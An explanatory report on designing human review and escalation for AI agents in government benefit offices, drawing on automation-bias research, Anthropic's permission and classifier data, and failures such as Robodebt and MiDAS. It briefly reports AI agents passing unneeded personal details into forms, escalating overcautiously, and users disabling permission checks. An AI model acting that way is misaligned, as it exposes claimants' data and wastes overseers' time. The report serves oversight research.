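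A classifier, a separate program that judges each action, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%), including 800 that a tester had approved. Human review added very little to this automated check in the test. Testers stopped only six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, so a person who reviewed only those 116 might have caught about 5% of them.

Anthropic sells the product and published these figures to support making the classifier the default. The testers also worked in a test environment, where a mistake could not destroy anything of their own, so they may have been less careful than an official who has to sign a decision about somebody's rent. But the commands were clearly dangerous, whereas errors in a benefit case are often hard to see.

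Users examine plans more carefully than single commands. They reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests. Part of the difference must come from the plans themselves, since a user can reject a safe plan because they want something else. Even so, the difference suggests that an official should get one question about a whole renewal, such as whether a rise in income will last, rather than 20 requests to approve individual file searches and letters.

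Experience changes how people supervise agents. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that in an earlier Anthropic study, new users let Claude Code act without asking in about 20% of sessions. A summary on jc-aiwiki puts the figure at more than 40% for users with at least 750 sessions. Those users also interrupted the agent more often, with the rate rising from 5% to about 9%. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in. Anthropic's account, reposted in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), suggests that trust builds gradually, but that some users may simply be adjusting the settings to their taste.

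Not all of this looks like careful supervision. In Anthropic's later figures, 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. Officials normally have no such setting, but one with a long queue can get nearly the same result by approving everything quickly.

### From risk scores to agents

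The Allegheny screeners could correct a wrong score because they had information that did not come from the tool. Officials who work with an agent may not have such information. In the invented office, the agent decides which records to fetch, writes to the claimant and prepares the case. If it asks for the wrong month's payslip, the official receives a neat file that supports the wrong answer. An official who can open the tax record and phone the claimant is closer to the screeners' position.

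A bigger difference is that every call in Allegheny County went to a screener, including those with low scores, which let screeners find families whose risk the tool had underestimated. The equivalent cases at the benefits office are those that the agent should have escalated but didn't, and officials do not see them. The most encouraging finding about human review therefore does not apply to the 82% of cases that the agent settles alone.

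The kind of task matters too. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that researchers have found automation bias mostly in tasks with an answer that someone could know at the time, such as diagnosing a fault in a cockpit, and algorithm aversion mostly in forecasts, such as how a student will perform. Many benefit questions have answers that officials can check, such as whether a payslip shows $1,400. Officials may therefore be more inclined to accept an agent's reading of a document than the studies of risk scores would suggest. Whether an increase in income will last is a forecast, and officials may trust their own judgement too readily when they make it.

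Fatigue probably affects officials as well as programmers, though perhaps less. The five officials have 1,800 cases a month, or about 17 each per working day. If 10% of the agent's proposals are wrong, an official sees one or two errors a day, which makes it easier to stay alert than when nearly every request is safe. Reading a case for 15 minutes is also a different task from glancing at a line of code. Nobody has yet published a comparable test with benefits officials, so the 13.6% catch rate is a warning rather than an estimate of how they would perform.

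The last difference will grow with time. The screeners had made decisions without a score for years, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired after the tool was introduced would do as well. A new official in the invented office would see only the difficult renewals and might never learn what an ordinary one looks like, which would make it harder to notice when the agent has treated an unusual case as normal. It would help to have new staff process some routine renewals without the agent, though this would use some of the office's 150 spare hours.

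### Which remedies have worked?

Asking people to decide before they see the machine's proposal is one of the more promising remedies, and Green thinks it deserves further study. In a 2021 experiment with 199 participants, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this and other designs that make people think before they accept advice. The designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did, but did not eliminate it. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that worked best, so an agency that relies on staff feedback might drop the most effective ones.

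Deciding first can also make people cling to a wrong answer. All the participants in *What is Human in Judgment?* decided first, and they rejected good advice more often than they accepted bad advice. The experiment had no group that saw the advice first, so it can't show whether the order was the cause. Deciding first also takes time. If it added three minutes to each escalated case, the hypothetical office would need another 90 hours a month, which would raise its load from 75% to 90%.

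The evidence for giving officials fewer cases and more time is mostly indirect. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of how AI advice affects pathologists' judgements, found that the advice had more influence under time pressure. People who reported more professional experience relied on it less, which could also lead them to ignore correct advice. The catch rate of Anthropic's testers fell by about 12 percentage points as requests accumulated. These findings don't show how many more errors officials would catch if an agency cut their caseload by a third, for example.

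According to the studies Green reviews, explanations of an algorithm's predictions do not help people make better use of them, and can increase trust in a recommendation that is wrong. In one study this happened even when the explanation had nothing to do with how the algorithm worked. The researchers writing in The Parliament Magazine report that people did not learn to disregard bad recommendations, even after an explanation and repeated use. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, everyone who had AI advice could see how each characteristic affected an applicant's grade, but they still followed the discriminatory AI as often as the fair one.

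Explanations of this kind describe the algorithm, but the Allegheny screeners had access to the facts about the family. This is one more reason to show benefits officials the documents themselves.

Training helps somewhat, but Green cites evidence that automation bias persists even when people have been trained and clearly instructed to verify the output. Feedback might help more, because officials who never learn which of their decisions were wrong cannot adjust. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study asked for feedback, but the experiment did not test it.

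Holding people accountable for their decisions can also reduce automation bias, according to earlier research that De-Arteaga and colleagues cite. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise finds that the strength of the bias seems to vary with accountability, the task and the interface. An official who has to give a claimant reasons may well read the file more carefully. But if the agency blames officials for errors they had no time to find, it repeats the mistake that Green saw in Detroit.

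The largest differences in these studies came from changing the system instead of the reviewer. Replacing the discriminatory AI with the fair one removed the gender difference in the professionals' choices, although they were no more willing to follow the fair AI than the discriminatory one. Anthropic's classifier stopped more than six times as many dangerous commands as people did. The invented office could use ordinary code to check names, dates and amounts before a case reaches an official. Officials would then have more time for checks that code cannot do, such as phoning a former employer to ask whether $900 was old wages.

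## How has escalation failed in real administrations?

Several of the worst failures of automated government began because no official received the case, or because the official who did could not see or change what mattered. Public inquiries and auditors have since examined some of these failures in detail. Experiments on human review start at a later point, when someone already has a case to check.

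Most of the systems followed rules that people had written, and the Dutch one used a statistical model. Social Security's telephone bot comes closest to an AI agent, but it mainly answers common questions. These examples therefore reveal little about mistakes peculiar to language models, such as misreading a letter or inventing a fact. They are better evidence about the arrangements around the software, such as when a case goes to a person and what that person can do, which an AI agent would also need. All of them went badly enough for someone to investigate, so they cannot show how often automation fails.

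As of early December 2026, no published inquiry seems to have examined a comparable failure by a language-model agent in a public body. That may only be because few such agents decide cases alone and agencies publish little about them.

### Michigan's fraud findings

In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency began using MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System. The $52 million system was meant to save money by flagging fraud and removing human review from the claims process, according to Bridge Michigan's *Michigan changed unemployment rules. Now 648,000 may have to repay benefits* (2021). MiDAS compared claimants' reports with employers' records. When they did not match, it could find that a claimant had committed fraud and set a penalty without an employee reading the file. Some innocent people faced fines of tens of thousands of dollars, FOX 17's *New state audit highlights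 state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) reports.

An official should have decided these cases, because fraud means misleading the agency on purpose, and a mismatch between two figures does not show intent. Often the claimant had not made a mistake. The agency frequently averaged wages over a quarter, so someone who worked in January and claimed benefits in March could appear to have earned wages in March too.

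MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases as fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The state later re-examined its fraud findings in two groups. The second row of the table is an interim count from the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017).

| Who made the fraud finding | Cases re-examined | Share the state reversed |
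|---|---|---|
| Software alone | More than 20,000 | 93% |
| Software, with some staff involvement | 14,454 of about 28,000 | 47.5% |

The error rate was half as high in the cases that staff handled, but those cases may have been easier to get right, because nobody had assigned cases to the two groups at random. The agency's phrase "some level of staff involvement" could also cover anything from reading the whole file to pressing a key. Even if staff caused the whole difference, almost half of the fraud findings they had a part in were wrong. In 72% of those reversals, the agency had averaged quarterly wages, so many of the staff were probably looking at the same misleading figure as the software.

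Sources differ on how many people were harmed. Government Technology reports that the agency acknowledged falsely accusing about 20,000 people while MiDAS ran without human backup. Bridge Michigan puts the number at 40,000 people with valid claims, perhaps because its figure includes cases in which staff were somewhat involved.

The agency had early warnings. In April 2014 Winston Wheaton, a judge who heard claimants' appeals, attributed one fraud finding to a "glitch" in MiDAS, and other judges' decisions also mentioned the data problem. The software kept making fraud findings on its own until August 2015. An appeal corrects only one case, so somebody has to notice when several appeals point to the same fault. In 2016 the state's auditor general said the agency needed to explain better to people why it was accusing them, which would also have made it easier to appeal.

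Since August 2015 only trained staff have decided whether a claimant committed fraud. The state agreed to wider reforms in 2017 and paid $20 million in 2022 to settle a class action. In December 2023 it was still working on a $78 million replacement for MiDAS, and the agency's director was still explaining the system's 93% error rate in a letter to the state's auditors (Dale 2023).

### Robodebt

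Australia's Robodebt scheme used averages too, on a far larger scale. It took a person's annual income from the tax office, spread it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights, and compared the result with the income the person had reported while on benefits. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, lost the job, and claimed benefits for the remaining 13 fortnights. Averaging gives an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight, including the 13 with no earnings. The software would then calculate a debt for benefits the person was entitled to.

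A mismatch of this kind is a good reason to ask an employer for payslips, and officials used to do so. Robodebt replaced manual income checks with automated ones, which the government expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years, according to *Robodebt*, an account by a political party, the Australian Greens. People who received a notice had to disprove the debt themselves, sometimes with payslips from a job they had left years before.

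By Christmas 2016 the scheme was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, according to the Law Society Journal's *Crude, cruel and unlawful*. Spending 15 minutes on each would have taken officials 5,000 hours a week, the work of more than 130 full-time staff. The expected savings therefore depended on leaving officials out. In 2021 the Federal Court found that the scheme had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from more than 400,000 people.

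The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry, reported in July 2023. It found that the scheme produced inaccurate results and broke the income rules in the Social Security Act, according to a summary by Australia's financial regulator (APRA, 2024). The commission described the automated system as "extremely rigid" because the software would keep applying a rule until a person changed it, according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*. The commission also called "removing the human element" a key factor in the harm, which the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) later quoted.

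Putting officials back into the process could have helped only if they had been free to get the payslips and to drop the case when the average proved wrong. An official who averaged the same annual income by hand would have calculated the same unlawful debt.

The government cut all debts based on averaging to zero in 2020, and the prime minister, Scott Morrison, apologised that June. The Australian Government later accepted, at least in principle, all 56 of the commission's recommendations, but it has been slower to act on them. The commission wanted a consistent legal framework for automated decisions and a body to audit them. According to an opinion piece in The New Daily (2026), neither existed by April. Carney argues in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that the reforms protect individuals' rights better than before but do little about the structural causes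 of such schemes.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax authority also pays childcare benefit, which covers part of the cost of nurseries and childminders. From 2013 it used a statistical model to give applications a risk score. The model sent the applications with the highest scores to officials, who checked them by hand, and it did not reject anyone itself. Formally, then, the authority had the human review that Michigan and Australia lacked.

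The officials also needed to know why each application had come to them, but according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), they got no explanation. They knew that the model rated an application as risky, but not which facts had raised the score. One of those facts was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality.

An official who does not know why a file has arrived has to search all of it for something wrong, and a year of childcare paperwork usually contains a small mistake. As the authority and the courts then read the law, a parent who could not account for part of the costs might lose the whole benefit. If a parent had received €9,000 for the year and could not prove that she had paid €200 of her own share, the authority could demand all €9,000 back.

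The affair harmed tens of thousands of families, and many fell deep into debt. The model did not cause all of this harm. The authority also found many of the families by investigating whole childminding agencies at once, and in those investigations people rather than software decided whom to suspect.

In December 2020, a parliamentary committee concluded in *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice") that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It criticised ministers, the tax authority, parliament and the administrative courts. The Dutch data protection authority separately found that the tax authority had used applicants' nationality unlawfully and in a discriminatory way, and fined it €2.75 million in 2021. By then the tax authority had stopped using the model. The government resigned in January 2021 and offered affected parents at least €30,000 each.

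A person looked at every application the model flagged. But in the terms of the invented benefits office example, the officials received the escalated case without the rule that had triggered it. They also had little room to respond proportionately when they found a mistake.

### Australia's cancelled jobseeker payments

While the royal commission was investigating Robodebt, another Australian system was cancelling benefits unlawfully. Unemployed people on income support have to apply for jobs, attend appointments and complete similar tasks. Those who repeatedly fail can enter a "penalty zone", where they lose the payment after a third failure. They must then wait four weeks and apply again.

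An official at Services Australia, the agency that pays benefits, decided whether the person had a reasonable excuse for that last failure. If the official recorded that there was none, the software cancelled the payment immediately.

This matched the law until April 2022, when Parliament changed "must" to "may". Previously, the department had to reduce or cancel the payment if there was no reasonable excuse. After the change, an official also had to consider whether cancellation was the right response in the person's circumstances. The government's explanation of the bill gave the example of someone who misses a morning appointment but turns up later the same day.

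The software and procedures did not change, so officials kept deciding about the excuse while the software cancelled payments. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against federal agencies, concluded that the system restricted officials' use of their discretion and that officials did not themselves consider whether to cancel a payment.

At least 964 people lost their payments this way between April 2022 and July 2024. Another 45 had payments cancelled automatically under a related provision after the department had decided to pause cancellations. *Urgent employment services reform needed to address compliance failings and restore trust* (2025), by the charity Brotherhood of St. Laurence, also cites this total. These numbers are small compared with Robodebt's, but the payment is below the poverty line, so people who lose it are unlikely to have savings.

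Lack of staff cannot explain this failure. The 964 cancellations averaged about 36 a month nationwide. If officials had spent 15 minutes considering the further question in each case, it would have taken them about nine hours a month in total.

The Ombudsman found a more ordinary cause in the employment department, where policy staff assumed that the lawyers knew the cancellations were automatic, and the lawyers assumed that the policy staff understood what the new wording meant. The department told the Ombudsman that it had given no legal consideration to how the change would affect automatic cancellations, and that the amendments were never designed to support automated decisions. It believed that the new law merely reflected existing practice. Neither its quality checks nor those of Services Australia found the error. Parliament had also required the department to set up protections for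 people who use digital employment services, but more than three years later it had not done so.

The department paused these cancellations in July 2024 but did not formally tell the Ombudsman about the problem until that December. Deloitte, a consultancy, then reviewed the whole computer system and could not give assurance that its decisions were sound. The Ombudsman published a second report in December 2025, and the department accepted the recommendations that concerned it, according to DEWR's *Secretary's statement in response to Ombudsman's report* (2025).

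This may be the most useful of the five cases for designers of agents. Each of the 964 files had gone to an official who had the authority to decide and did decide something, but the question had become too narrow. An agent's escalation screen could fail in the same way if officials used it only to record whether a claimant had sent a payslip, and the software determined the consequences.

### Telephone bots in the United States

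Sometimes a citizen knows that a case needs a human official but cannot reach one. The US Social Security Administration (SSA), which pays pensions and disability benefits, has an AI bot on its national telephone line that answers 74 common questions. Automation of all kinds handled almost 2.9 million calls a month in the financial year to September 2025, up from about 300,000 a year earlier, according to *Social Security Administration's Telephone Metrics* (2025), an audit by the agency's inspector general.

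The bot should pass any question outside those common ones to a human. John McGing, a former Social Security employee, called on behalf of his son to ask how to prevent overpayments that the government might later reclaim. KFF Health News' *Social Security Praises Its New Chatbot* describes how the bot kept repeating prepared answers and did not respond to the keys he pressed. Eventually it malfunctioned, and he reached a staff member. Government Executive (2025) mentions other news reports of callers the bot did not put through.

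The Social Security Administration (SSA), however, calls its phone bot a big success, and AARP, an organisation for older Americans, explains that callers can try to get past it by saying "agent". The inspector general found that the SSA's published figures were accurate and that its telephone service had improved overall. The agency served 68 million callers in the year, 65% more than in the year before.

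About 25 million other calls ended without service. Some people hung up while waiting, some found every line busy, and others missed the return call or never got one. If staff had not returned a call by the end of the day, the agency cancelled it, and the caller had to start again. The published waiting time excludes all these calls. It also counts anyone who accepts the first offer of a return call as having waited zero minutes, so if one caller holds for 28 minutes and three others accept the first offer, the average is seven minutes.

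| Measure, September 2025 | Average |
|---|---|
| Published waiting time | 7 minutes |
| Time on hold for callers who did not take a return call | 19 minutes |
| Wait for a return call | 1 hour 2 minutes |

Nextgov's *SSA phone wait times longer than publicly reported metrics, per OIG report* (2025) notes that the Social Security Administration no longer publishes how long callers wait on hold. The agency's commissioner told lawmakers that it had changed its measures to avoid discouraging people from calling.

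The audit does not show how many callers the bot helped, and the inspector general did not audit the new telephone platform. In the agency's post-call survey, 87% of respondents said their problem was resolved at the first contact, but callers who deal only with the automated service do not get the survey. If McGing had given up, his call would have counted as "handled by automation". Marcela Escobar-Alava, a former chief information officer at the agency, told KFF Health News that her team had worked on such a bot but wanted to clean up the information behind it first.

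Adding staff seems to have shortened waits on the national line. The number of people answering it fell from about 4,700 to just over 4,000 by June 2025. In July the agency began moving about 1,000 local office staff a day onto the line, and the published waiting time dropped from 13.3 to 7.5 minutes. The audit did not check what happened to those employees' usual work.

The tax authority, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), had a similar problem with its online chat for people who owe tax. Taxpayers start with a chatbot that gives prepared answers, and can reach a member of staff at the end. But the system verified their identity only if they had picked certain options at the start. Those who had picked other options reached a person who was not allowed to discuss their account. The IRS began testing a fix in March 2025.

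TIGTA's *Opportunities Exist to Improve the Quality of Chat Applications* (2026), an audit by the IRS's inspector general, counted about 636,000 live chats over 2023 and 2024 and classed 54% of them as unresolved. That total includes people who left before reaching anyone, a group that tripled between the two years. The figure is approximate because the data was poor. One report showed a single employee handling 603 chats at once, when the limit was three. Chats counted as resolved included those in which staff had only referred the taxpayer to another part of the IRS. The agency had made the chat service permanent without assessing whether it worked. It agreed with all nine of the auditors' recommendations.

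The auditors did not test the IRS's voice bots, which handle far more people. Ground News' digest *The 10 Most Serious Problems Taxpayers Have With The IRS* reports that the agency received over 100 million calls in the 2025 financial year. It routed about 35 million of them to voice bots, and staff answered about 30 million. TIGTA's *Limited Testing Showed Taxpayers May Not Receive the Service They Expect* (2025) describes an earlier inspection, which made 412 test calls to 103 ordinary telephone lines. The IRS cut callers off on 28 of the lines and kept them on hold for at least 30 minutes on 18. The IRS reported an average wait of 3.4 minutes that season, based on only 35 of its lines.

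It is therefore unclear whether callers can get past the tax bots and whether the bots solve their problems. The Taxpayer Advocate Service, an office inside the IRS that represents taxpayers, asked the agency in *MSP #3* to start measuring both. The agency replied that it already surveys users about their satisfaction. In those surveys, 80% of taxpayers found the IRS chatbots unhelpful, according to MeriTalk.

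### Where the escalation broke down

These failures happened at different points between the software and the official. The table sorts them by stage.

| Stage of failure | What happened | Clearest example |
|---|---|---|
| No trigger | Software completed a decision that called for judgement | Michigan's computer-only fraud findings |
| A trigger set for savings | A mismatch produced a demand for money instead of a check by staff | Robodebt |
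| An uninformed official | The official received the case without the reason for it | Dutch childcare benefits |
| An overloaded official | Staff had too little time for each person | IRS online chat |
| A citizen unable to escalate | The person could not reach anyone able to help | Social Security's telephone bot |
| No record of who decided | The file did not show that anyone had made the decision | Jobseeker payments |

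Several cases belong in more than one row. Michigan also wanted to save money, and people who received Robodebt notices also struggled to find anyone who would look at their payslips. Fixing one stage can leave problems in the next, as Michigan's 47.5% reversal rate for cases involving staff suggests.

The savings trigger is the easiest to copy by accident, because an agency's budget includes the cost of reviews but not most of the harm to claimants. Robodebt's planners had a trigger that reliably detected mismatches, but it sent the work of resolving them to the claimant.

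Evidence of overload is weaker. TIGTA read transcripts from 40 employees and found that 24 had handled several chats at once, which it warned could worsen service and lead someone to disclose tax details to the wrong person. The number of employees handling chats had also fallen from 159 to 127. Handling several chats at once is poor service, but the audit did not measure how many wrong answers it caused. The case of the German tax officials who barely checked their randomly selected returns is a closer parallel to a benefits office.

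A citizen can have a formal right to review and still not reach an official with the power to change the decision. An opinion piece in The New Daily describes an Australian system in which a department or tribunal that reviews a decision can only order a new assessment, and the software then produces the new decision.

A missing decision is the hardest failure to see from inside. A jobseeker's file would show that an official had entered a failure and that a cancellation followed. An auditor could easily conclude that an official had decided to cancel, when nobody had. Australian law can treat a computer's decision as the department secretary's own, so on paper the department's most senior official may have decided a case without knowing it existed. In Britain's Horizon scandal, by contrast, the missing records concerned faults in the software.

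Unlike Robodebt's software, a language-model agent could read a claimant's letter about a lost job, and it might have escalated the case. But its mistakes could be harder to correct. Robodebt made the same mistake in every averaged debt, so the government could identify the debts and cancel them all. An agent might misjudge one claimant's letter and another's payslip, with no common fault to search for, so each victim might have to win a separate appeal.

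### Who took the blame?

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish predicted that when a complex automated system fails, blame will tend to fall on the nearest human operator, even if that person had little control over what the system did. She compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which collapses in a crash to protect the people inside, because blaming the operator protects the reputation of the technology and those who built it.

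Elish's examples include the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009. At Three Mile Island, the control panel misled operators about whether a crucial valve had closed. On flight 447, the autopilot disconnected and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand, which they had seldom practised at high altitude. Early accounts of both accidents focused on human error. Elish argues that the blame placed on the operators and pilots was out of proportion to their control, not that they made no mistakes.

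The benefit scandals mostly turned out differently. Australia's government wrote that former ministers bore "ultimate responsibility" for Robodebt, and that the royal commission had found serious failings in the public service. In 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former public servants, including two former department heads, had breached their code of conduct. It could not penalise those who had already left. In the Netherlands the whole cabinet resigned, but its prime minister, Mark Rutte, also led the next one. Dutch prosecutors decided not to charge the tax authority. Michigan's Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that claimants could sue the state for damages, and taxpayers paid for the settlement.

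No inquiry in these cases put the main blame on a junior official, but the cases are a poor test of Elish's theory. Michigan and Robodebt had removed the officials who would have been the nearest operators, so there was hardly anyone in that position to blame. Formal inquiries also take years and question senior people under oath, whereas Elish was interested partly in how the press and public assign blame soon after an accident.

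Before any inquiry, the blame fell on the claimants. Michigan told innocent people that they had committed fraud, and some faced criminal charges. Under Robodebt, people had to disprove debts they did not owe, and Dutch parents had to repay money because of small errors in their paperwork. Elish was not writing about the public, but her central point, that blame can fall on someone with very little control, fits these claimants well, since they had even less control over the software than an operator would.

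The theory fits better where a person worked directly with the machine. Britain's sub-postmasters used Horizon every day but could not inspect its workings, and some went to prison for its errors. In the Detroit facial recognition case, the police chief and the companies blamed the officers who had relied on the match. The jobseeker case shows a slight sign of the same pattern. One of the Ombudsman's seven recommendations was annual training for staff in using discretion, although the software had cancelled payments before they could use any. The other six concerned systems, planning and the law, so the Ombudsman clearly did not see the officials as the main problem.

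Escalation puts a person back beside the machine, in the position Elish warned about. Suppose an official in the invented office spends 15 minutes on a file the agent prepared and then ends a benefit, but the agent had fetched the wrong month's payslip. The log records the official's name, the time and the decision, but not who chose to employ five officials instead of eight or who left the payslip's date off the screen. The office should therefore record who set the threshold, the staffing and the screen design, and keep those names with the log for as long as a claimant can appeal.

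## How can an agency test its escalation design and decide when to loosen it?

Whoever set the escalation threshold in the hypothetical benefits office is accountable for it and needs evidence that it works. The audit log cannot show whether the agent and the officials were right, so someone has to review a sample of past cases and establish the correct answer for each. The office needs those answers before it can sensibly decide whether the agent should settle more cases alone or fewer.

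### Seven measures and how each can mislead

| Measure | What it counts | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Missed escalations | Cases the agent settled alone that should have gone to an official | An agent that escalates everything has none |
| Needless escalations | Escalated cases that the agent could properly have settled | The number also falls when the agent escalates too little |
| Errors caught by officials | The share of the agent's wrong proposals that officials correct | It leaves out every case that officials never received |
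| Override rate | The share of reviewed cases in which the official departs from the proposal | A good agent and a careless official both make it low |
| Time per case | Minutes an official spends on a review | A long review may only mean slow software |
| Waiting time | Time from escalation to decision | It improves when officials rush |
| Reversals on appeal | Decisions that an appeal overturns | Many claimants with a wrong decision never appeal |

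Suppose the office lets the agent settle another 200 renewals a month. Waits get shorter, needless escalations fall, and officials have more time for each remaining case. If the agent decides 20 of those renewals wrongly, none of these measures will show the errors, and managers who track only workload will report an improvement.

Appeals would reveal only some of the errors, and only after a delay. If the agent gets 80 renewals a month wrong and one in 20 affected claimants appeals, the office receives four appeals a month.

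The 1,500 cases that the law or the office's rules reserve for an official are never needless escalations, even if the official agrees with the agent every time.

### Checking the cases that nobody escalated

To find missed escalations, someone has to draw cases at random from the 8,200 renewals that the agent settles alone and review them in full. Reviewing the 1,800 escalated renewals more carefully will not find any.

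Suppose officials review 300 of these renewals, which takes 75 hours, and find no errors. The true error rate could still be above zero. If it is *p*, the chance of drawing 300 correct cases in a row is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The usual upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.01

If the error rate were above 1%, at least 95% of such samples would have contained an error, so the office can be fairly confident that the rate is no higher than 1%. But a 1% rate would still mean 82 wrong renewals a month out of 8,200. If the sample had contained a single error, the upper bound would be about 1.6%, or 130 renewals.

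If a sample contains no errors, the upper bound on the error rate is roughly three divided by the number of cases. To bring the bound down to 0.1%, the office would need 3,000 cases without an error, which would take 750 hours, more than the five officials have in a month. It could combine ten monthly samples of 300, but only if the agent, the rules and the mix of claimants stayed much the same throughout.

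The calculation also assumes that reviewers recognise every error they see. German tax officials checked randomly selected returns no more thoroughly than others, and missed a lot. If reviewers in the benefits office noticed only 80% of errors, the bound would rise to about 1.25%, or roughly 100 wrong renewals a month. Reviewers should therefore work out the answer from the documents before they see what the agent did. They should also check whether the agent should have sent the case to an official. If a claimant asked to speak to a person and never reached one, the agent missed an escalation even if the claimant got the right amount.

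A simple random sample contains few people from small groups. If 160 of the 8,200 claimants are self-employed, a sample of 300 will include about six of them, far too few to tell whether the agent handles irregular income well. The office could review all 160 once, which would take 40 hours, and keep that result separate from the estimate for the whole caseload.

### Testing officials with planted errors

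To measure how many errors officials catch, the office needs cases in which it already knows the agent's proposal is wrong. It can create these cases, as Anthropic did in an experiment with programming agents by showing testers a dangerous command in place of an ordinary request.

Suppose the office plants 50 wrong proposals among the escalated cases and officials catch 40. The catch rate is 80%, but with only 50 cases the plausible range (a 95% interval) runs from about 67% to 89%. If the agent makes 180 wrong proposals a month, officials may be letting through about 20 to 60 of them.

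These numbers are much too small to judge individual officials. If each official is given ten planted errors, one who catches seven could easily be as good at spotting them as one who catches nine.

The result also depends on the kinds of error used. An official who spots a payslip with someone else's name on it may still miss one from the wrong month. The office should copy the kinds of error found in its random samples and successful appeals, in roughly the same proportions.

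Planted cases deceive the staff, if only briefly, and they take up time that officials could spend on real claimants. The deception is easier to defend if officials know that the office plants errors, though not when, and if managers agree beforehand not to use the results for discipline. The office should tell officials the correct answer soon after they decide, so that they can learn from it. Knowing about the programme may make officials more careful. The test would then be a poor guide to how they behaved before it started, but claimants would benefit from the extra care for as long as the programme continued.

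A planted error must never go into a real claimant's file, since an official who missed it might end that person's benefit. The test needs an invented claimant, and ordinary code that stops any letter or payment for that case number. Someone also needs to answer the telephone as the invented employer, or officials who call to check, as the office wants them to, will discover the test. Staff should mark the case as a test in a part of the log that reviewers cannot see, and leave it out of the published figures. Fifty cases take 12.5 hours. Planting ten a month for five months spreads out the work and keeps errors from becoming noticeably more common, which might make officials more alert.

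IMDA recommends regular audits of human approvals, using override rates, response times and a search for "outlier" reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from the norm. An auditor can use this search to find unusual reviewers, but not to work out why they differ. In the invented office, each official decides about 360 escalated cases a month. If four of the five officials each override the agent seven times and the fifth does so 43 times, the fifth may be careless, or may be the only one who opens the claimants' letters. An auditor could find out by re-deciding a sample of cases from all five officials, without knowing who handled which.

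### Releasing an agent in stages

Testing can reveal some faults before an agent handles a live case. IMDA describes tests that Google ran with Singaporean agencies on computer use agents, including one that helped people apply for social assistance. In a significant number of cases, this agent entered personal details that the application did not need. Its recorded reasoning suggested that it sometimes treated the details as relevant and sometimes acted as if it had to pass on everything it had received. A test that checked only whether the form was complete would have missed the unnecessary details.

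The next step is often a shadow run, in which the agent works on real cases but its decisions have no effect. Officials decide as before, without seeing the agent's answers, and staff compare the decisions afterwards. Where the agent and the official differ, a second official finds out which was right. Staff should also check some of the cases where the two agree, because both may have relied on the same wrong tax record. A shadow run cannot test some things, such as whether claimants understand the agent's letters, because the agent sends none.

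Then the agent may act, but only after an official approves each action. The invented office does not have enough hours to approve all its renewals, so it would have to start with some of them. Six hundred renewals a month would take 150 hours. This stage is particularly informative because officials see both the cases the agent would have settled alone and those it would have escalated. It should also include planted errors, because a long run of approvals proves little if officials have stopped reading the cases.

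After that, the agent acts first and officials review every case soon after. An error can now reach the claimant, so the office should review renewals while it can still cancel the letter and the payment. In the last stage, officials review only a sample, and the limits on what a sample can detect apply.

### Utah's prescription pilots

Utah has approved a scheme with almost exactly these stages. In October 2026 Nolla Health, a private company operating with the state's permission, began using AI to issue first prescriptions for acne treatments. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) relaxes certain state rules for 12 months and expressly does not endorse the technology.

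According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), a physician approves every prescription in the pilot's first stage, which is limited to 100 patients. In the second stage, which covers 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions alone and a physician reviews them afterward, on a daily basis. In the third stage, physicians check a weekly sample.

To help judge whether each stage has enough patients to reveal a rare but serious error, the table gives the chance that at least one would occur among the patients in that stage, with 3,000 patients for comparison.

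| True rate of serious errors | 100 patients | 500 patients | 3,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | 99% | Over 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 39% | 95% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 5% | 26% |

The first two stages should therefore expose a common fault, but they would probably miss one that affects one patient in 1,000. The weekly sample may not add much. If physicians read 20 prescriptions a week, finding no serious errors in a year would still be compatible with an error rate of about one in 350.

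For acne creams this may be acceptable. The AI can choose only from treatments approved in advance, and it handles neither severe acne nor oral medicines, so a serious error should be unlikely. The same numbers would be poor grounds for letting an agent end benefits. ASCO AI in Oncology also reports that, according to the company, clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations. That figure does not measure how serious the disagreements were.

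An earlier Utah pilot has already produced results. Since January 2026 the company Doctronic has used AI to renew existing prescriptions for about 190 common medicines. The AI must pass a case to a physician if it is complex, contains conflicting information or falls outside the guidelines, and patients and pharmacists can ask for a physician at any time. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives figures for the first five months, when physicians reviewed every case:

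- The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations.
- It escalated the other 28%, and physicians called 31% of those escalations "overly cautious".

Out of every 100 requests, the AI escalated about nine needlessly and recommended about six renewals that the first physician did not accept. An agency can learn both numbers only while people review every case.

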